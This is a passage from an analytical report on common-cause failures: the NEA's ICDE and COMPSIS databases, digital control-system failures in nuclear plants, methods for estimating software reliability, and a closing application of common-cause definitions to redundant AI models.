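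The reports compare each sample with the rest of the database, but the comparison can mislead when a report's topic determines the result. Harsh environment, for example, is nine times as common among the external-factor events as in the database as a whole, but analysts chose those events because an external factor was involved.

The experts' judgement matters most when they decide why some equipment survived. The Nuclear Energy Agency acknowledges that the reason is often hard to identify and that the rest of the group may sometimes have survived by luck. An expert who has to name a defence in such cases may credit whichever test happened to find the fault.

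The studies also overlap. The eight samples in the table total 623 events, but some events appear in several samples. For example, 10 of the 53 modification events are also marked for safety culture, and 7 are multi-unit failures. Two analysts who have worked for the operating agent, Gunnar Johanson and Mattias Håkansson, contributed to the studies of modifications, testing, intersystem events and external factors. Their involvement helps keep the methods consistent, but agreement between the studies is weaker evidence than it would be if separate teams had studied separate events.

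### Whether plants or regulators have changed their practice

There is little public evidence that the Nuclear Energy Agency's (NEA) studies of these failures have changed design, maintenance or testing. The NEA writes its reports for designers, operators and regulators, and one of ICDE's objectives is to develop defences, including indicators that inspectors could use. But in its summary of ICDE's phase VIII, the agency judges the project by the analyses it has completed and names no plant or regulator that changed a practice because of them. The event records show plants correcting their own faults, but the plants did so before the studies existed.

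The clearest sign of outside use is a workshop with the Nordic PSA Group in October 2018, where risk specialists examined the events that had affected several systems. They discussed when a risk model should include such failures and how to estimate their probability. They also pointed out that ICDE's records had no field for intersystem failures. ICDE now collects cross-component events as a separate category, but the workshop probably didn't prompt this, since in 2017 Kreuser and Johanson had already described the guidelines for it as almost final.

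The number of recorded events fell after 2000, including those related to safety culture. The topical reports can't explain this decline, because the first appeared in 2015. The first component reports, on pumps and diesels, came out in 1999 and 2000, so plants had very little time to read them and change their maintenance before the decline.

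## Collecting computer-system failures in COMPSIS, 2005 to 2011

Computers became available for nuclear plant control systems in the 1980s, and plants adopted them as their analogue equipment aged and spare parts became hard to find. The computers brought a new way for redundant equipment to fail together. Control channels that run the same program contain the same errors, so the same input can make them all fail at the same moment, whereas two pumps of the same design wear out at different speeds. When the NEA began work on COMPSIS, no established international database recorded how such systems failed, and the agency used ICDE as its model for building one.

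### From task group to joint project

Two NEA committees, one for regulators and one for safety research, set up a task group on computer-based systems in 1996. Its members shared failure reports through a trial database in Microsoft Access and published their reporting rules as the NEA's *Computer-Based Systems Important to Safety (COMPSIS) Reporting Guidelines* (1999). The rules largely followed those of the IRS, the international system for reporting individual nuclear events. Countries were to report any computer failure that met their national reporting criteria.

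The rules also separated faults by where they enter a system. If a computer meets its system requirements but doesn't do what the plant needs, the requirements are wrong. If it meets its detailed hardware and software specifications but still fails, the fault lies in the design. If it doesn't meet the specifications, something has broken or briefly malfunctioned. The group listed requirements faults as a class for hardware but not for software, although software requirements later became one of the project's main concerns.

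By early 2003 the task group had concluded that the subject needed fuller data and deeper analysis. The NEA's safety committee approved preparations that June, and the project began in January 2005. According to the NEA, the ten members were Finland, Germany, Hungary, Japan, Korea, Slovakia, Sweden, Switzerland, Chinese Taipei and the United States. Japan and Slovakia left when the first period ended in 2007. The other eight continued for a second period, which they extended by a year to December 2011.

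France and Canada never joined COMPSIS, and Japan did not take part from 2008 onward. The NEA names all three as countries that run many plants with digital control systems, so the project then lacked three of the largest potential sources of data.

The operating agent was the Institute for Energy Technology in Halden, Norway, which was not a member country. The NEA gives the budget as 100,000 euros a year, which is consistent with the ten members of the first period. *NEA joint projects* (NEA News, 2011) shows that it had fallen to 80,000 by 2011, when ICDE had about 120,000 for eleven countries. If the COMPSIS budget was 100,000 euros in each of the first three years and 80,000 in each of the next four, the members spent 620,000 euros centrally, or roughly 6,300 per event collected.

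### Coding an event and getting it published

A COMPSIS event is a fault, error, failure or unexpected behaviour involving a computer-based system important to safety. The definition is broader than that of an ICDE event because one component is enough, and it includes faults that the computer detected and handled without any outside effect. However, countries selected events by their national reporting criteria, and plants seldom have to report faults that the equipment handled by itself.

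ICDE's coders choose one root cause and one coupling factor. COMPSIS's coders could instead draw a chain, with root causes at one end, the reported event in the middle, and observed or possible consequences at the other end. They could describe the barrier that had failed, or had been missing, at each link. They could also state whether two causes had to occur together or in a particular order. For the event itself, the main codes were these:

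| Field | Permitted values |
|---|---|
| Type of deficiency | Hardware, systematic or not; software, in ten classes such as syntax, interface, data and function; secondary fault; command fault; middleware fault |
| Behaviour over time | Transient, intermittent, permanent |
| Dependency | Single; multiple, either independent or dependent; common-cause; systematic |
| Stage at which the fault entered | Requirements, design, choice of ready-made parts, manufacture, installation, operation, maintenance, modification |
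| Confidence in a code | Confirmed, expert judgement, reported |

The last field was an improvement on ICDE, which has no equivalent for root causes. But COMPSIS had no impairment vector, shared cause factor or time factor. Its guidelines referred coders to the same NRC definition of a common-cause failure that ICDE uses, and coders then chose "common-cause" from the list. The description might include the number of redundant channels that had failed, but an analyst couldn't count them from the codes.

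The person supplying the data first created a record of the event, which nobody else could see while its status was "open". Once the supplier submitted it, the other members could see it while the operating agent checked it against the guidelines. The agent then returned it as "pending" for corrections. After a second submission and check, the supplier gave final approval and the agent published the record. Published records were available only to people with access to the database, under the confidentiality rules. If new information turned up later, the supplier had to create a new version, which went through the same steps.

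Events could take a long time to get through this process. According to GRS, Germany's participant, two of the country's eight events were still open in June 2011. In one case, GRS had finished its work but the plant's operator hadn't commented on it. In the other, the operator and the manufacturer were still looking for the cause.

The members spent most of the first period on this system. They were still revising the guidelines in late 2007, after nearly three years, and at the end of that year 35 of the 40 events in the database were open or pending. According to the NEA's final report, the effort spent on the guidelines limited the number of events. The guidelines justify using structured records instead of plain written reports on the grounds that analysts can search them and look for correlations, but that advantage depends on having many records.

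### What the members collected

By the end of 2011 the database held 99 events, and members had published 82 of them. The NEA gives the following codes for the published events.

| Field | Number of events |
|---|---|
| Area of the root cause | Hardware 31, software 12, commands 5 |
| Behaviour over time | Transient 34, permanent 33, intermittent 15 |
| Dependency | Single 47, common-cause 16, dependent 8, multiple 7, systematic 2, independent 1 |

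The first row covers only 48 of the 82 events, so the ratio of 31 hardware causes to 12 software causes leaves out the other 34. "Commands" probably means that the equipment worked but received a wrong signal, as it does in fault-tree analysis.

The 16 common-cause failures make up about 20 percent of the published events. By comparison, about 1 percent of the failure events in pairs of American motor-driven pumps disable both pumps. But the COMPSIS figure isn't an alpha factor, because a plant may not have to report the failure of one processor in a redundant system that keeps working. If only one in ten single failures reached the database, the 47 recorded would represent 470, and the common-cause share would fall to about 3 percent.

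The count of 16 is also uncertain because the codes overlap. A programming error present in every channel is both systematic and a common cause, and coders may have chosen "dependent" or "systematic" for some such events. Including both categories would raise the number to 26.

Few of the events seem to have concerned the most important safety equipment. By the end of the first period, coders had rated 27 of the affected systems on an international scale in which category A is the most important for safety. Three were in category A, and eleven performed functions that the scale doesn't cover. Most of the computers in the records controlled systems such as feedwater and the turbine, whose failure can disturb a reactor but doesn't disable its protection.

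The first period almost certainly produced 40 events, although the NEA's final report gives 22 in its summary and conclusions and 40 in its chapter on the period. The NEA's earlier report on that period lists 10 open events, 25 pending, 1 awaiting approval and 4 approved, and GRS also gives 40. Analysts had already studied 27 events by July 2007, so the total can't have been only 22 at the end of that year. The smaller number is probably a copying mistake, since 22 of the 40 events came from pressurised-water reactors. The final report also lists 11 events awaiting approval instead of 1, so its list adds up to 50. One of the 40 was an anonymised version of a real event, which the members used as an example.

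### The study of forty events

In May 2011 a subcommittee of the members studied 40 events and sorted them under four root causes: hardware failures, human error, software failures and system issues. About 18 of the events belonged to the first two groups and about 22 to the last two. This seems to reverse the pattern in the coded records, where hardware outnumbers software 31 to 12. The difference comes at least partly from the "system issues" category, which included false signals and electrical interference, described by the analysts as mostly hardware failures.

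The analysts found 35 separate causes under the four headings, nearly one for every event. GRS had also seen no clear concentration of causes in the first period's data.

Several events appear under more than one of the four categories, and the analysts' tables of consequences and remedies use nine headings instead of four. The study's descriptions of individual cases are more useful than its totals.

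### Failures that redundancy did not stop

The most fully documented event took place on 10 May 2000 at a German pressurised-water reactor running at 93 percent of full power. To repair a faulty neutron detector outside the reactor, staff had to pull out an assembly that held four detectors. They first marked the assembly's signals as "faulty" in the digital control system so that the software would ignore them when calculating the core's power distribution.

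The software ignored them there, but a second piece of logic passed the "faulty" status to the limitation system, which reduces power or stops control rods from moving before a reactor comes near its safety limits. Three faulty signals were enough to make that system cut the generator's output sharply and block the control rods. Some of its protective functions were unavailable for 14 minutes. The separate reactor protection system still worked and, according to the NEA's account, would probably have shut the reactor down if the plant had been at full power.

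The plant had replaced the hard-wired version of this system with software in 1998. The designers had not considered that staff might withdraw all four detectors at once, and the tests had apparently covered the loss of only one. Afterwards the operator added software modules that keep signals marked "faulty" from spreading.

The coder classed the event as a common-cause failure. This is plausible because the marked signals went to all four redundant sections of the control equipment, but the record lists only one affected system and doesn't include which redundant parts failed. If all the signals passed through one piece of faulty logic, the event was a single fault with wide effects. The coder also rated the effect on the plant as "critical", a grade meant for major system damage, although the plant kept running at reduced power.

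In another case, the program installed in a plant's core protection calculators didn't match its requirements document. These computers use sensor readings to work out how close the reactor fuel is to its limits, and they can shut the reactor down. All four of the plant's channels used the same program, so the mismatch made all four officially inoperable. An ICDE coder would need to know whether the calculators would still have shut the reactor down in an emergency. If not, this was a complete failure of all four channels. If they would have, it was a breach of the rules in which nothing failed. It isn't clear from the NEA's account which it was.

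GRS describes a clearer common-cause failure. Someone had changed the driver software for a card that reads measurements, and the new version treated certain unsigned numbers as signed. If the card used 16-bit numbers, for example, the two versions would agree on every value up to 32,767, but the new one would read 40,000 as −25,536. Temperatures in the normal range came through correctly, so nobody noticed until a periodic test, when the signal jumped out of range. The other redundant channel had the same error. The person responsible for the change hadn't ordered a full test because they hadn't foreseen its effects.

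A similar numerical error caused a machine to move unexpectedly. The program divided one number by another, got 0.5, and tried to store the result as a whole number. Depending on the programming language, the computer would have stored 0 or 1 or reported an error. Every copy of the program would have made the same error each time it performed that division.

Redundant channels can also depend on a shared part. The automatic voltage regulator on one plant's main generator had two redundant channels that both relied on a single converter. When the converter failed, the plant lost control of the voltage and the reactor eventually shut down. The analysts recommended a separate converter for each channel. An analyst who knew about the shared converter would enter it in a risk model as a separate item, much as ICDE leaves shared service water outside the boundary of a diesel generator. If the analyst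 had only a diagram showing two redundant channels, they would greatly underestimate the chance of losing both.

Some failures came from reloading software. At one plant, staff loaded the wrong version of a program, and the system started an unneeded protective action. In two other events, staff loaded the wrong values into core protection calculators for a new fuel cycle. In these cases the program may have been sound, and testing the original software would not have prevented the event.

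In another event, one of two redundant power supplies had deteriorated unnoticed because it still worked at normal temperature. When the air conditioning for the control equipment broke down, the heat raised the supply's voltage. The equipment it powered switched off to protect itself, the feedwater control failed, and the reactor shut down. GRS notes that the designers hadn't sufficiently considered that a failing supply could deliver too much voltage.

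### Lessons on requirements, configuration data and changes

The analysts concluded that weak requirements were among the most significant reasons why systems and software failed. They classified six of the 40 events as defects in requirements or design. In one, engineers replacing a feedwater controller changed a software requirement without considering that the device that positions the control valve might fail mechanically. The plant lost control of the reactor's water level, and the reactor shut down. In another, designers hadn't fully worked out the path and dimensions of a refuelling machine, and the machine was damaged.

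The study groups these two cases with that of the core protection calculators, but they differ from it. Reviewers can find where a program departs from its requirements by tracing each requirement through to the code, but this will not reveal errors in the requirements themselves. Finding the feedwater error would have required somebody who understood the valve.

Requirements can also leave out how people use equipment. In one plant, the software behind a pushbutton lacked a routine to filter out contact bounce, in which one press registers as several. So an operator's command to change the reactor's water level went far beyond the intended value, and the reactor shut down. The German limitation system had a similar lesson, that designers have to specify what the software should do during repairs and tests as well as in normal operation.

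The second lesson was to manage configuration data as carefully as program code. Configuration data are values such as set points, time constants, alarm priorities and the addresses a computer uses to reach its equipment. In one event a wrong address locked a component, and in another a wrong number stopped a limit switch from working in the direction the plant needed. If staff load the same values into every redundant channel, one typing error can affect all the channels.

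The analysts found that plants often made changes without first working out which items the changes would affect, and that records of changes and tests were sometimes missing. They recommended that plants identify the affected items before making a change, and that one team control all change requests and software versions.

They also recommended analogue parts for the watchdog timer, which detects that a computer has stopped responding, and for the switch that transfers control to the backup channel. Otherwise, a software error in either could disable both the main and backup channels. This is a sensible use of diversity, and plants can apply it without writing a second program.

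Most of the other advice was already in industry standards for nuclear software. The analysts also sorted the events by the development stages in those standards, so it is less surprising that they found errors at every stage and recommended checks at each one. The cases still give engineers examples of what happens when somebody skips a check. But the study, like ICDE's, had no comparison group, so it couldn't show which checks prevent the most failures.

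### Why there were so few events

The members discussed the small number of events at several meetings, and the NEA lists the reasons they gave. Many plants still used hard-wired safety systems, so they had few computers that could fail. Because of redundancy, single failures did not show up in the reporting systems. The root cause of a computer fault was also harder to find than that of a leaking pipe, which delayed the records. Some national coordinators lacked the staff to enter events promptly, and countries with many digital systems did not take part in the project.

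Germany's experience fits this account. The country had 17 reactors for most of the second period, and GRS regularly searched the reports that operators had to file, but it found only three new COMPSIS events between 2008 and mid-2011. The members had hoped to also use plants' maintenance databases and manufacturers' records, which would have contained many more minor faults. They seem to have made little use of these sources, since about 80 of the events came from licensee event reports, according to the NEA.

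The NEA also blames "excessive expectations" among some stakeholders, who wanted numbers for risk assessments soon. These expectations help explain the disappointment, though not the scarcity of events. The members thought a database fit for quantitative analysis might take another decade. If the second period's rate of about 15 events a year had continued, and one in five had been a common-cause failure, ten more years would have added about 30 common-cause failures. Analysts would have had fewer than 50 in total to divide among protection systems, feedwater controls, voltage regulators and other equipment.

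### No record of exposure

Even with more events, analysts could not have calculated failure rates from COMPSIS, because the database had no equivalent of ICDE's group-years. The coding guidelines contain no field for how many similar systems a plant had, how many redundant channels each contained, how often staff tested them, or over what dates the country had searched its files.

The plant records came closest to measuring exposure, since they gave the dates when each reactor started and stopped operating. An analyst could add up reactor-years from these dates but not the years that digital systems had run, because a reactor that started in 1980 might have installed its first safety-related computer in 2005 or not at all. The failure rate depends heavily on that missing figure. Sixteen common-cause failures would mean one per 125 system-years if the members' plants had run 200 relevant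 digital systems for ten years, but one per 1,250 if they had run 2,000.

The project had aimed to provide a basis for national risk analysis and, if possible, to estimate how often computer systems fail. In its final report, the NEA describes the first aim as ongoing and adds that data are available for national analyses. Analysts could use the data to check that a risk model includes the right kinds of failure, but not to estimate failure probabilities. The lack of exposure data also weakened the rule on access, because the steering group had no recorded measure of coverage to compare.

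Adding the fields would not have been difficult in principle, since ICDE had been collecting similar information for years and at least six of COMPSIS's members also belonged to ICDE. But each country would have had to compile an inventory of its plants' digital equipment, a heavy task for coordinators already struggling to enter events.

### How the project ended

The members wanted to continue the project. They had agreed to keep the Halden institute as operating agent until June 2014, and they expected more events as plants installed more digital equipment. The NEA's safety committee had at least some doubts, and in December 2011, the month the second period ended, it asked about the project's future.

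In June 2012 the NEA's secretariat told the committee that ICDE was willing to take on computer failures as a new type of component. ICDE would preserve COMPSIS's data and analyse the failures qualitatively, at no additional cost. The NEA published the final COMPSIS report a month later. It still included the members' recommendation for a third period, but the project did not continue into one.

The NEA's account of the closure doesn't include the committee's reasons. Cost may have been one, although the sums were small. Duplication was probably another, since Finland, Germany, Korea, Sweden, Switzerland and the United States were paying for both projects.

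The transfer had a clear advantage because ICDE's members included France, Canada and Japan, whose absence had hurt COMPSIS. But Hungary and Chinese Taipei would lose their place in the exchange unless they joined ICDE. ICDE also doesn't collect single failures, so 47 of the 82 events COMPSIS had published would not have qualified.

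## Recording and estimating digital failures since COMPSIS

According to the NEA, ICDE's digital category held only four events in February 2022, nearly ten years after ICDE took over from COMPSIS, and members had added none since 2018. Chatri and colleagues count ten events as of 30 March 2026, five of them complete CCFs. The category covers computers and programmable chips in systems important to safety, such as those that shut down the reactor or start emergency cooling.

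### A rate based on 59 group-years

ICDE's members have recorded ten events in 59 group-years of observation for digital equipment. That is about 0.17 per group-year, some 16 times the rate for the whole database. The gap is wider for complete CCFs, which occurred once every 12 group-years in digital equipment and once every 1,200 in the whole database. If these rates were right, a plant with four groups of digital equipment would lose one of them entirely about every three years.

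Chance can't account for the gap. If events occur at random, ten of them are compatible with a true rate between about 0.08 and 0.31 per group-year, and even the lower figure is eight times the average. The gap more likely comes from unrecorded exposure. ICDE's members operate 202 reactors, so one digital group in each would supply 202 group-years every year. The members have evidently documented only a few groups, and they may have started with those in which something had failed. If each reactor had two digital groups and the ten events came from ten years of operation, the exposure would be about 4,000 group-years and the rate 0.0025, a quarter of the average for all equipment.

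Half of the digital events are complete CCFs, compared with 8 percent of all events. Chance alone would produce this result in only about one in 1,800 samples of ten. Redundant computers that run the same program may be more likely to fail together. Coordinators may also hear mostly about total failures, because a fault in one channel that disappears after a restart leaves little record.

Chatri and colleagues report that the members want to draw qualitative lessons from the digital events for designers, operators and regulators. A planned study of these events has not started because more data are needed.

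### What happened to the COMPSIS events

The NEA has not published an account of what happened to the individual COMPSIS events. The single failures were outside ICDE's scope. Coders had marked 16 other events as common-cause failures, but ICDE's digital category held four events in 2022, so at least 12 of the 16 had not become ICDE records by then.

Several obstacles probably kept COMPSIS events out of ICDE. Many of the events concerned feedwater or turbine controls, whereas ICDE's examples of digital equipment are all protection systems. COMPSIS records also lacked fields that ICDE requires, so a coordinator would have had to go back to the plant's files to fill them in. Hungary and Chinese Taipei don't belong to ICDE, so no national coordinator could vouch for their events. The COMPSIS records presumably survive as an archive under that project's confidentiality terms.

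### The American counts

The most thorough recent search covers only American plants. Idaho National Laboratory examined for the NRC whether existing records could support failure rates for digital equipment, and *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (Liu, Ma and Lane, 2026) presents the results. The researchers searched the 1,580 licensee event reports from 2016 to 2023 for words such as "software" and "microprocessor" and found 206 candidates. After reading these, they kept 43, of which 23 involved hardware and 20 software. Digital failures caused 19 unexpected reactor shutdowns, about 5.6 percent of all such shutdowns in the period.

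The digital share of the reports rose from 1.4 percent in 2016 to 5.6 percent in 2023, or from roughly three events to roughly ten at about 200 reports a year. Plants were also using more digital equipment, so the increase doesn't show that the equipment became less reliable.

Liu and colleagues then searched a database run by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an American industry body. Plants use it to record many faults too minor to report to the regulator. The search found 636 probable digital failures between 1997 and 2023. Hardware played a part in 489 and software in 178; both played a part in 31. More than half were in radiation monitors and plant process computers, which mostly supply information and don't control safety equipment.

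The cause is unknown for 88.5 percent of the hardware events and 61.2 percent of the software events. That leaves 56 hardware events and 69 software events with a known cause, so hardware's large majority of the events may be misleading. For example, if a processor froze and worked again after a restart, the plant might have logged a hardware fault even if a programming error caused the freeze.

The records also don't consistently identify the device that failed, or give the number of similar devices, their operating hours or how often they had to operate. Processors failed 127 times in the 27 years, which is one failure in about 210 processor-years if American plants had 1,000 processors, or one in about 2,100 if they had 10,000. Liu and colleagues conclude that analysts can use the data to choose which kinds of failure to model, but not yet to make routine estimates of reliability. They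 recommend a coding guideline, a trial in which analysts code past events for the NRC's database, and an agreement with the industry on better device data.

They give no count of CCFs, but they summarise an earlier study by Brookhaven National Laboratory that does. It covered 2005 to 2015 and identified 97 digital events among 618 reports, including 18 potential or confirmed CCFs. A search had probably already selected those 618, since American plants file about 200 reports a year. The comparable Idaho figure is therefore 43 out of 206, not 43 out of 1,580.

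CCFs make up 19 percent of the Brookhaven events, almost the same share as in COMPSIS. The agreement is limited support for the figure, because COMPSIS also drew mostly on licensee event reports and the two collections probably share some events.

Brookhaven's count also gives a rough test of ICDE's rate. If half of the hundred or so American reactors had one group of digital safety equipment each in those eleven years, they would have had about 47 complete CCFs at ICDE's rate. Brookhaven found 18 CCFs of any severity, including doubtful ones. But 18 in one country is more than the ten that ICDE has from nine countries, so ICDE is probably missing events as well as exposure.

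Liu and colleagues also distinguish internal from external digital CCFs. In an internal CCF, redundant processors or programs fail in the same function, as in ICDE's definition. In an external CCF, a digital fault disables several pieces of plant equipment, for instance when one controller stops two pumps and closes a valve. They advise analysts to model external CCFs as explicit dependencies in the fault tree, because a beta or alpha factor describes only how similar components fail together.

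### Why software has no stable failure rate

Even with better records, failure rates would be harder to estimate for software than for pumps. Pumps wear out, so their failures arrive more or less at random, and a large enough sample gives a rate. A program instead contains its faults from the day it is installed and fails when the plant produces an input that reaches one of them. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) describes a software failure as a hidden defect plus a trigger. The German limitation system had run on software since 1998, but this fault didn't show until staff marked all four detectors in an assembly as faulty in May 2000. A software failure rate therefore depends on how often a plant supplies the trigger, so two plants with the same program can have very different rates.

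Four pumps that run for a year provide four pump-years of experience, but four channels that run the same program on nearly the same sensor readings for a year provide little more than one channel would. This is because an input that causes one channel to fail will usually cause them all to fail, although the channels may behave differently if their sensors disagree slightly or if one is out of service for maintenance.

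Each new software version is also a new population. A pump failure still describes pumps of that type after the repair, whereas programmers correct a software fault in every copy, so the recorded failure no longer describes the program in use. The new version may contain a new fault, as happened with the measurement card whose revised driver misread large numbers. A plant that updates its software every two years never has more than two years of experience with any version.

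The argument for pooling failure records is weaker for software than for equipment such as diesel generators. Generators in Finland and Canada are similar enough for analysts to combine their records, with some caution. But two shutdown programs from different suppliers may have almost nothing in common, in which case an average of their failures describes neither.

Engineers can instead test a program on many realistic inputs. If it passes n independent tests without a failure, its failure probability is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence. Showing that a shutdown program fails on fewer than 1 demand in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests, which is feasible. But the test inputs have to resemble those the plant will supply, and designers won't include situations they haven't foreseen.

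Testing takes too long to confirm much lower failure rates. Butler and Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that statistical methods can't establish the reliability that life-critical software needs. To show that a program fails less than once in a billion hours, a common target for critical aircraft systems, engineers would have to run it without failure for about three billion hours, or 340,000 years on one computer. Butler and Finelli extended the argument to systems that run several different programs at once, whose predicted reliability assumes that the programs fail independently. Nobody can confirm that assumption by experiment at such low failure rates.

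### Knight and Leveson's experiment

In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, computers run them in parallel, and a voter takes the majority answer. If three programs each fail on 1 input in 10,000, and do so independently, at least two will fail on the same input about 3 times in 100 million.

Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-version Programming* (1986). Working separately, 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system that had to read radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and checked 241 results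 for each input against a reference program that had already passed several million tests.

Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 percent of the inputs. If the programs had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. They did so on 1,255, about 100 standard deviations above the prediction. Three or more should have failed together less than once in the million tests, but they did so 704 times, including two inputs on which eight failed.

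One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from California failed on all of the same inputs. The Californian program failed 936 times in total. If their failures had been independent, the two programs would probably never have failed on the same input.

The students had made mistakes in the same places. For example, each program had to determine whether three points lie on a straight line, which is true if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the second case. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first also failed on all 37 inputs that made the second fail. About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs.

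Voting among groups of three programs still reduced failures about 18-fold, from an average of 7 inputs in 10,000 for a single program to about 4 in 100,000. If the programs had failed independently, the reduction would have been more than 600-fold.

Knight and Leveson rejected independence only for this one problem, and noted that the programs, at 327 to 1,004 lines, were far smaller than most real control systems. Even so, their paper started a long dispute with Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of the method, and several of his former students. Avizienis and his former students argued that the students who wrote the programs had followed a casual process instead of the strict one developed at UCLA, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that experiments at UCLA had found few identical faults.

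In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson pointed out that the students had tested their own programs before the 200 acceptance tests, and that the programs were at least as reliable as those from UCLA experiments with published failure rates. The later UCLA experiment had counted faults but had not tested whether failures coincided, and faults that look unrelated in the code can still make programs fail on the same input. A NASA-led group, which included one of the critics, John Kelly, ran 20 programs from four universities on 921,000 inputs and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

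Knight and Leveson have the stronger argument, since their critics offered no experiment showing that a stricter process makes failures independent. A better process might still reduce the number of shared failures, though Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded from a formal model that minor changes in how programmers work would not make much difference.

The critics had a better point about what counts as a failure. They argued that a voter passes on a wrong answer only if the programs make similar errors. Railway signals around Gothenburg, for example, turn red whenever two programs disagree, so it does little harm if both are wrong in different ways. This distinction helps less in a reactor shutdown system, where the final answer is either to shut down or not, so two programs that are both wrong must give the same answer.

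Developers long used N-version programming mostly in safety-critical systems because it was expensive, but people are trying it again now that language models write programs cheaply, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026).

### Estimating without a failure count

Risk analysts still have to represent digital shutdown systems in their models, and one way to begin is to agree on how such systems can fail. DIGREL, an OECD Nuclear Energy Agency task group on digital reliability, produced a common list of failure modes for risk analysis, the *Failure Modes Taxonomy* (2015). Such lists include a program crashing, hanging, responding late or giving a wrong answer. The group intended the taxonomy as a basis for later modelling and a structure for collecting data.

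A taxonomy is useful when records are poor, because a plant often knows that a processor froze even if it never learns why. It also lets analysts compare risk models from different countries. But it gives no probabilities, and Liu and colleagues found that the existing taxonomies still don't share a single set of categories.

Shorthill and colleagues instead estimate the shared fraction of software failures from features of the design. They adapted a method for hardware in which analysts mark a system from A (poor) to E (ideal) on eight defences against CCFs. Each mark carries points, and the total divided by 100,000 is the beta factor. In their example, eight identical processors, two in each of four divisions, compare sensor readings with limits and decide whether the reactor should shut down. The marks for a failure of all eight were these:

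| Defence | Mark | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy and diversity | A | 23,976 |
| Input similarity | A+ | 10,112 |
| Understanding | A | 7,992 |
| Human-machine interface | C | 379 |
| Tests | C | 379 |
| Analysis | D | 45 |
| Control | D | 28 |
| Safety culture | E | 7 |
| Total | | 42,918 |

The software beta is 0.429, compared with 0.045 for the hardware of the same processors. The two processors in each division, which receive the same sensor readings, have a separately calculated software beta of 0.568. Together the two betas account for 99.7 percent of software failures, so a processor's software almost never fails alone.

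The method works before a system has any operating history, and it shows designers which changes would help most. If the processors ran partly different software and earned a B for diversity, the first beta would fall to about 0.23. But Shorthill and colleagues chose the weights and deliberately gave the most to diversity, so the high result for identical software follows largely from their assumptions. A small scoring change can also produce an impossible result. One mark lower for testing in both calculations would bring the two betas to a total of 1.03, implying more shared failures than total failures, and the analyst would have to scale them down.

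A beta factor must also be multiplied by a total failure probability. *An Integrated Risk Assessment Process of Safety-Related Digital I&C Systems* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2022) describes a method called BAHAMAS for estimating that probability when there is very little test data. It treats software faults as the result of human errors during development and estimates those errors with human reliability analysis. In the paper's example, this gave 1.87 failures in 10,000 demands for each processor. Multiplying by the beta factor of 0.429 gives a probability of 0.8 in 10,000 that the software of all eight processors fails. Zhang and colleagues call BAHAMAS a rough estimate for early development. About 16,000 tests on realistic inputs without a failure would be more convincing evidence that the real probability for each processor is below 1.87 in 10,000.

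Analysts can also ask experts for estimates, as earlier studies for the NRC recommended where data are sparse. Experts know things about the design and the development team that no database records. But Knight and Leveson's experiment gives some reason to doubt such estimates. They asked the students how reliable their programs were, and the median of the 21 answers was 95 percent, or one failure in 20 runs, while the median program failed about once in 10,000 runs. Some students may have meant the chance that their program contained no faults, but an expert panel could misunderstand a question in the same way.

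According to CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*, the European Union's HARMONICS project tried to combine statistical testing, formal verification and an analysis of possible failure mechanisms to produce failure probabilities and beta factors for risk studies. Formal verification proves mathematically that a program meets its specification, which can rule out whole classes of programming error, but it can't show that the specification is right. Weak requirements were among the main causes of the failures recorded in COMPSIS.

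Regulators can avoid needing a probability by assuming that the software fails in every channel and asking whether the plant could still cope. Zhang and colleagues note that analysts have mostly assessed diversity and backup systems in this deterministic way. NEA members have also worked towards a common position on CCFs within and between digital systems. Garcia's paper, *Nuclear Energy Agency's Consensus Position on the Common Cause Failure*, presents a framework for evaluating these failures.

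This approach is robust because it doesn't depend on anyone's estimate of the software's reliability. But it treats likely and very unlikely failures alike, so a plant may pay for a backup system that hardly reduces its risk. A compromise is to keep the software failure in the risk model and try a wide range of probabilities for it. If the plant's total risk stays acceptable even at the highest plausible value, the analysts don't need to know the true probability.

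## Identifying and coding common-cause failures of AI systems

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are like other software in that every copy has the same faults. Companies now have models vote on answers, review each other's work and stand in for each other, but this protects users only if the models don't fail together.

### Which AI failures meet ICDE's test

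ICDE counts an event as a common-cause failure only if a shared cause impairs at least two similar components that do the same job in one system. Models that vote on the same question are such components, as are a company's main and fallback AI providers. A model that checks another's work fits the definition less well, because writing and checking are different jobs. But under the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's manual, a group can contain components with different functions, such as suction and discharge valves, so a coder can reasonably group the writer with the checker.

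Most people who use a chatbot have no backup for it. The provider runs many copies of its model, but these protect users only against broken servers. If an update worsens a model that a million people rely on, the harm may be great, but it isn't a failure of redundant systems, because each user has only one, like a plant with a single pump. The case therefore falls outside ICDE, though COMPSIS would have included it. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) uses the word monoculture for a field in which one algorithm makes all the decisions of a certain type.

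An AI common-cause failure is an event in which two or more AI components that should back each other up fail on the same task, or at nearly the same time, as a direct result of one shared cause. A component means the model together with its instructions, its tools and the servers that run it, since a fault in any of these can spoil an answer. The table applies the definitions to some typical cases, although ICDE and COMPSIS cover only nuclear plants.

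| Case | CCF | ICDE event | COMPSIS event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three models vote, and all give the same wrong answer because of an error in their shared training data | Yes, complete | Yes | Yes |
| A model writes a faulty program, and the checking model misses the fault because it has the same blind spot | Yes, complete | Yes | Yes |
| The main and fallback providers both stop because they rent the same data centre | Yes, complete | Yes | Yes |
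| A change of instructions makes two redundant models slightly worse | No | Yes | Yes |
| An update worsens a model that millions of people use without a backup | No | No | Yes |
| Twenty employers use different models, and all reject the same applicant | Only if the rejections were mistakes | Only if the rejections were mistakes | Only if the rejections were mistakes |

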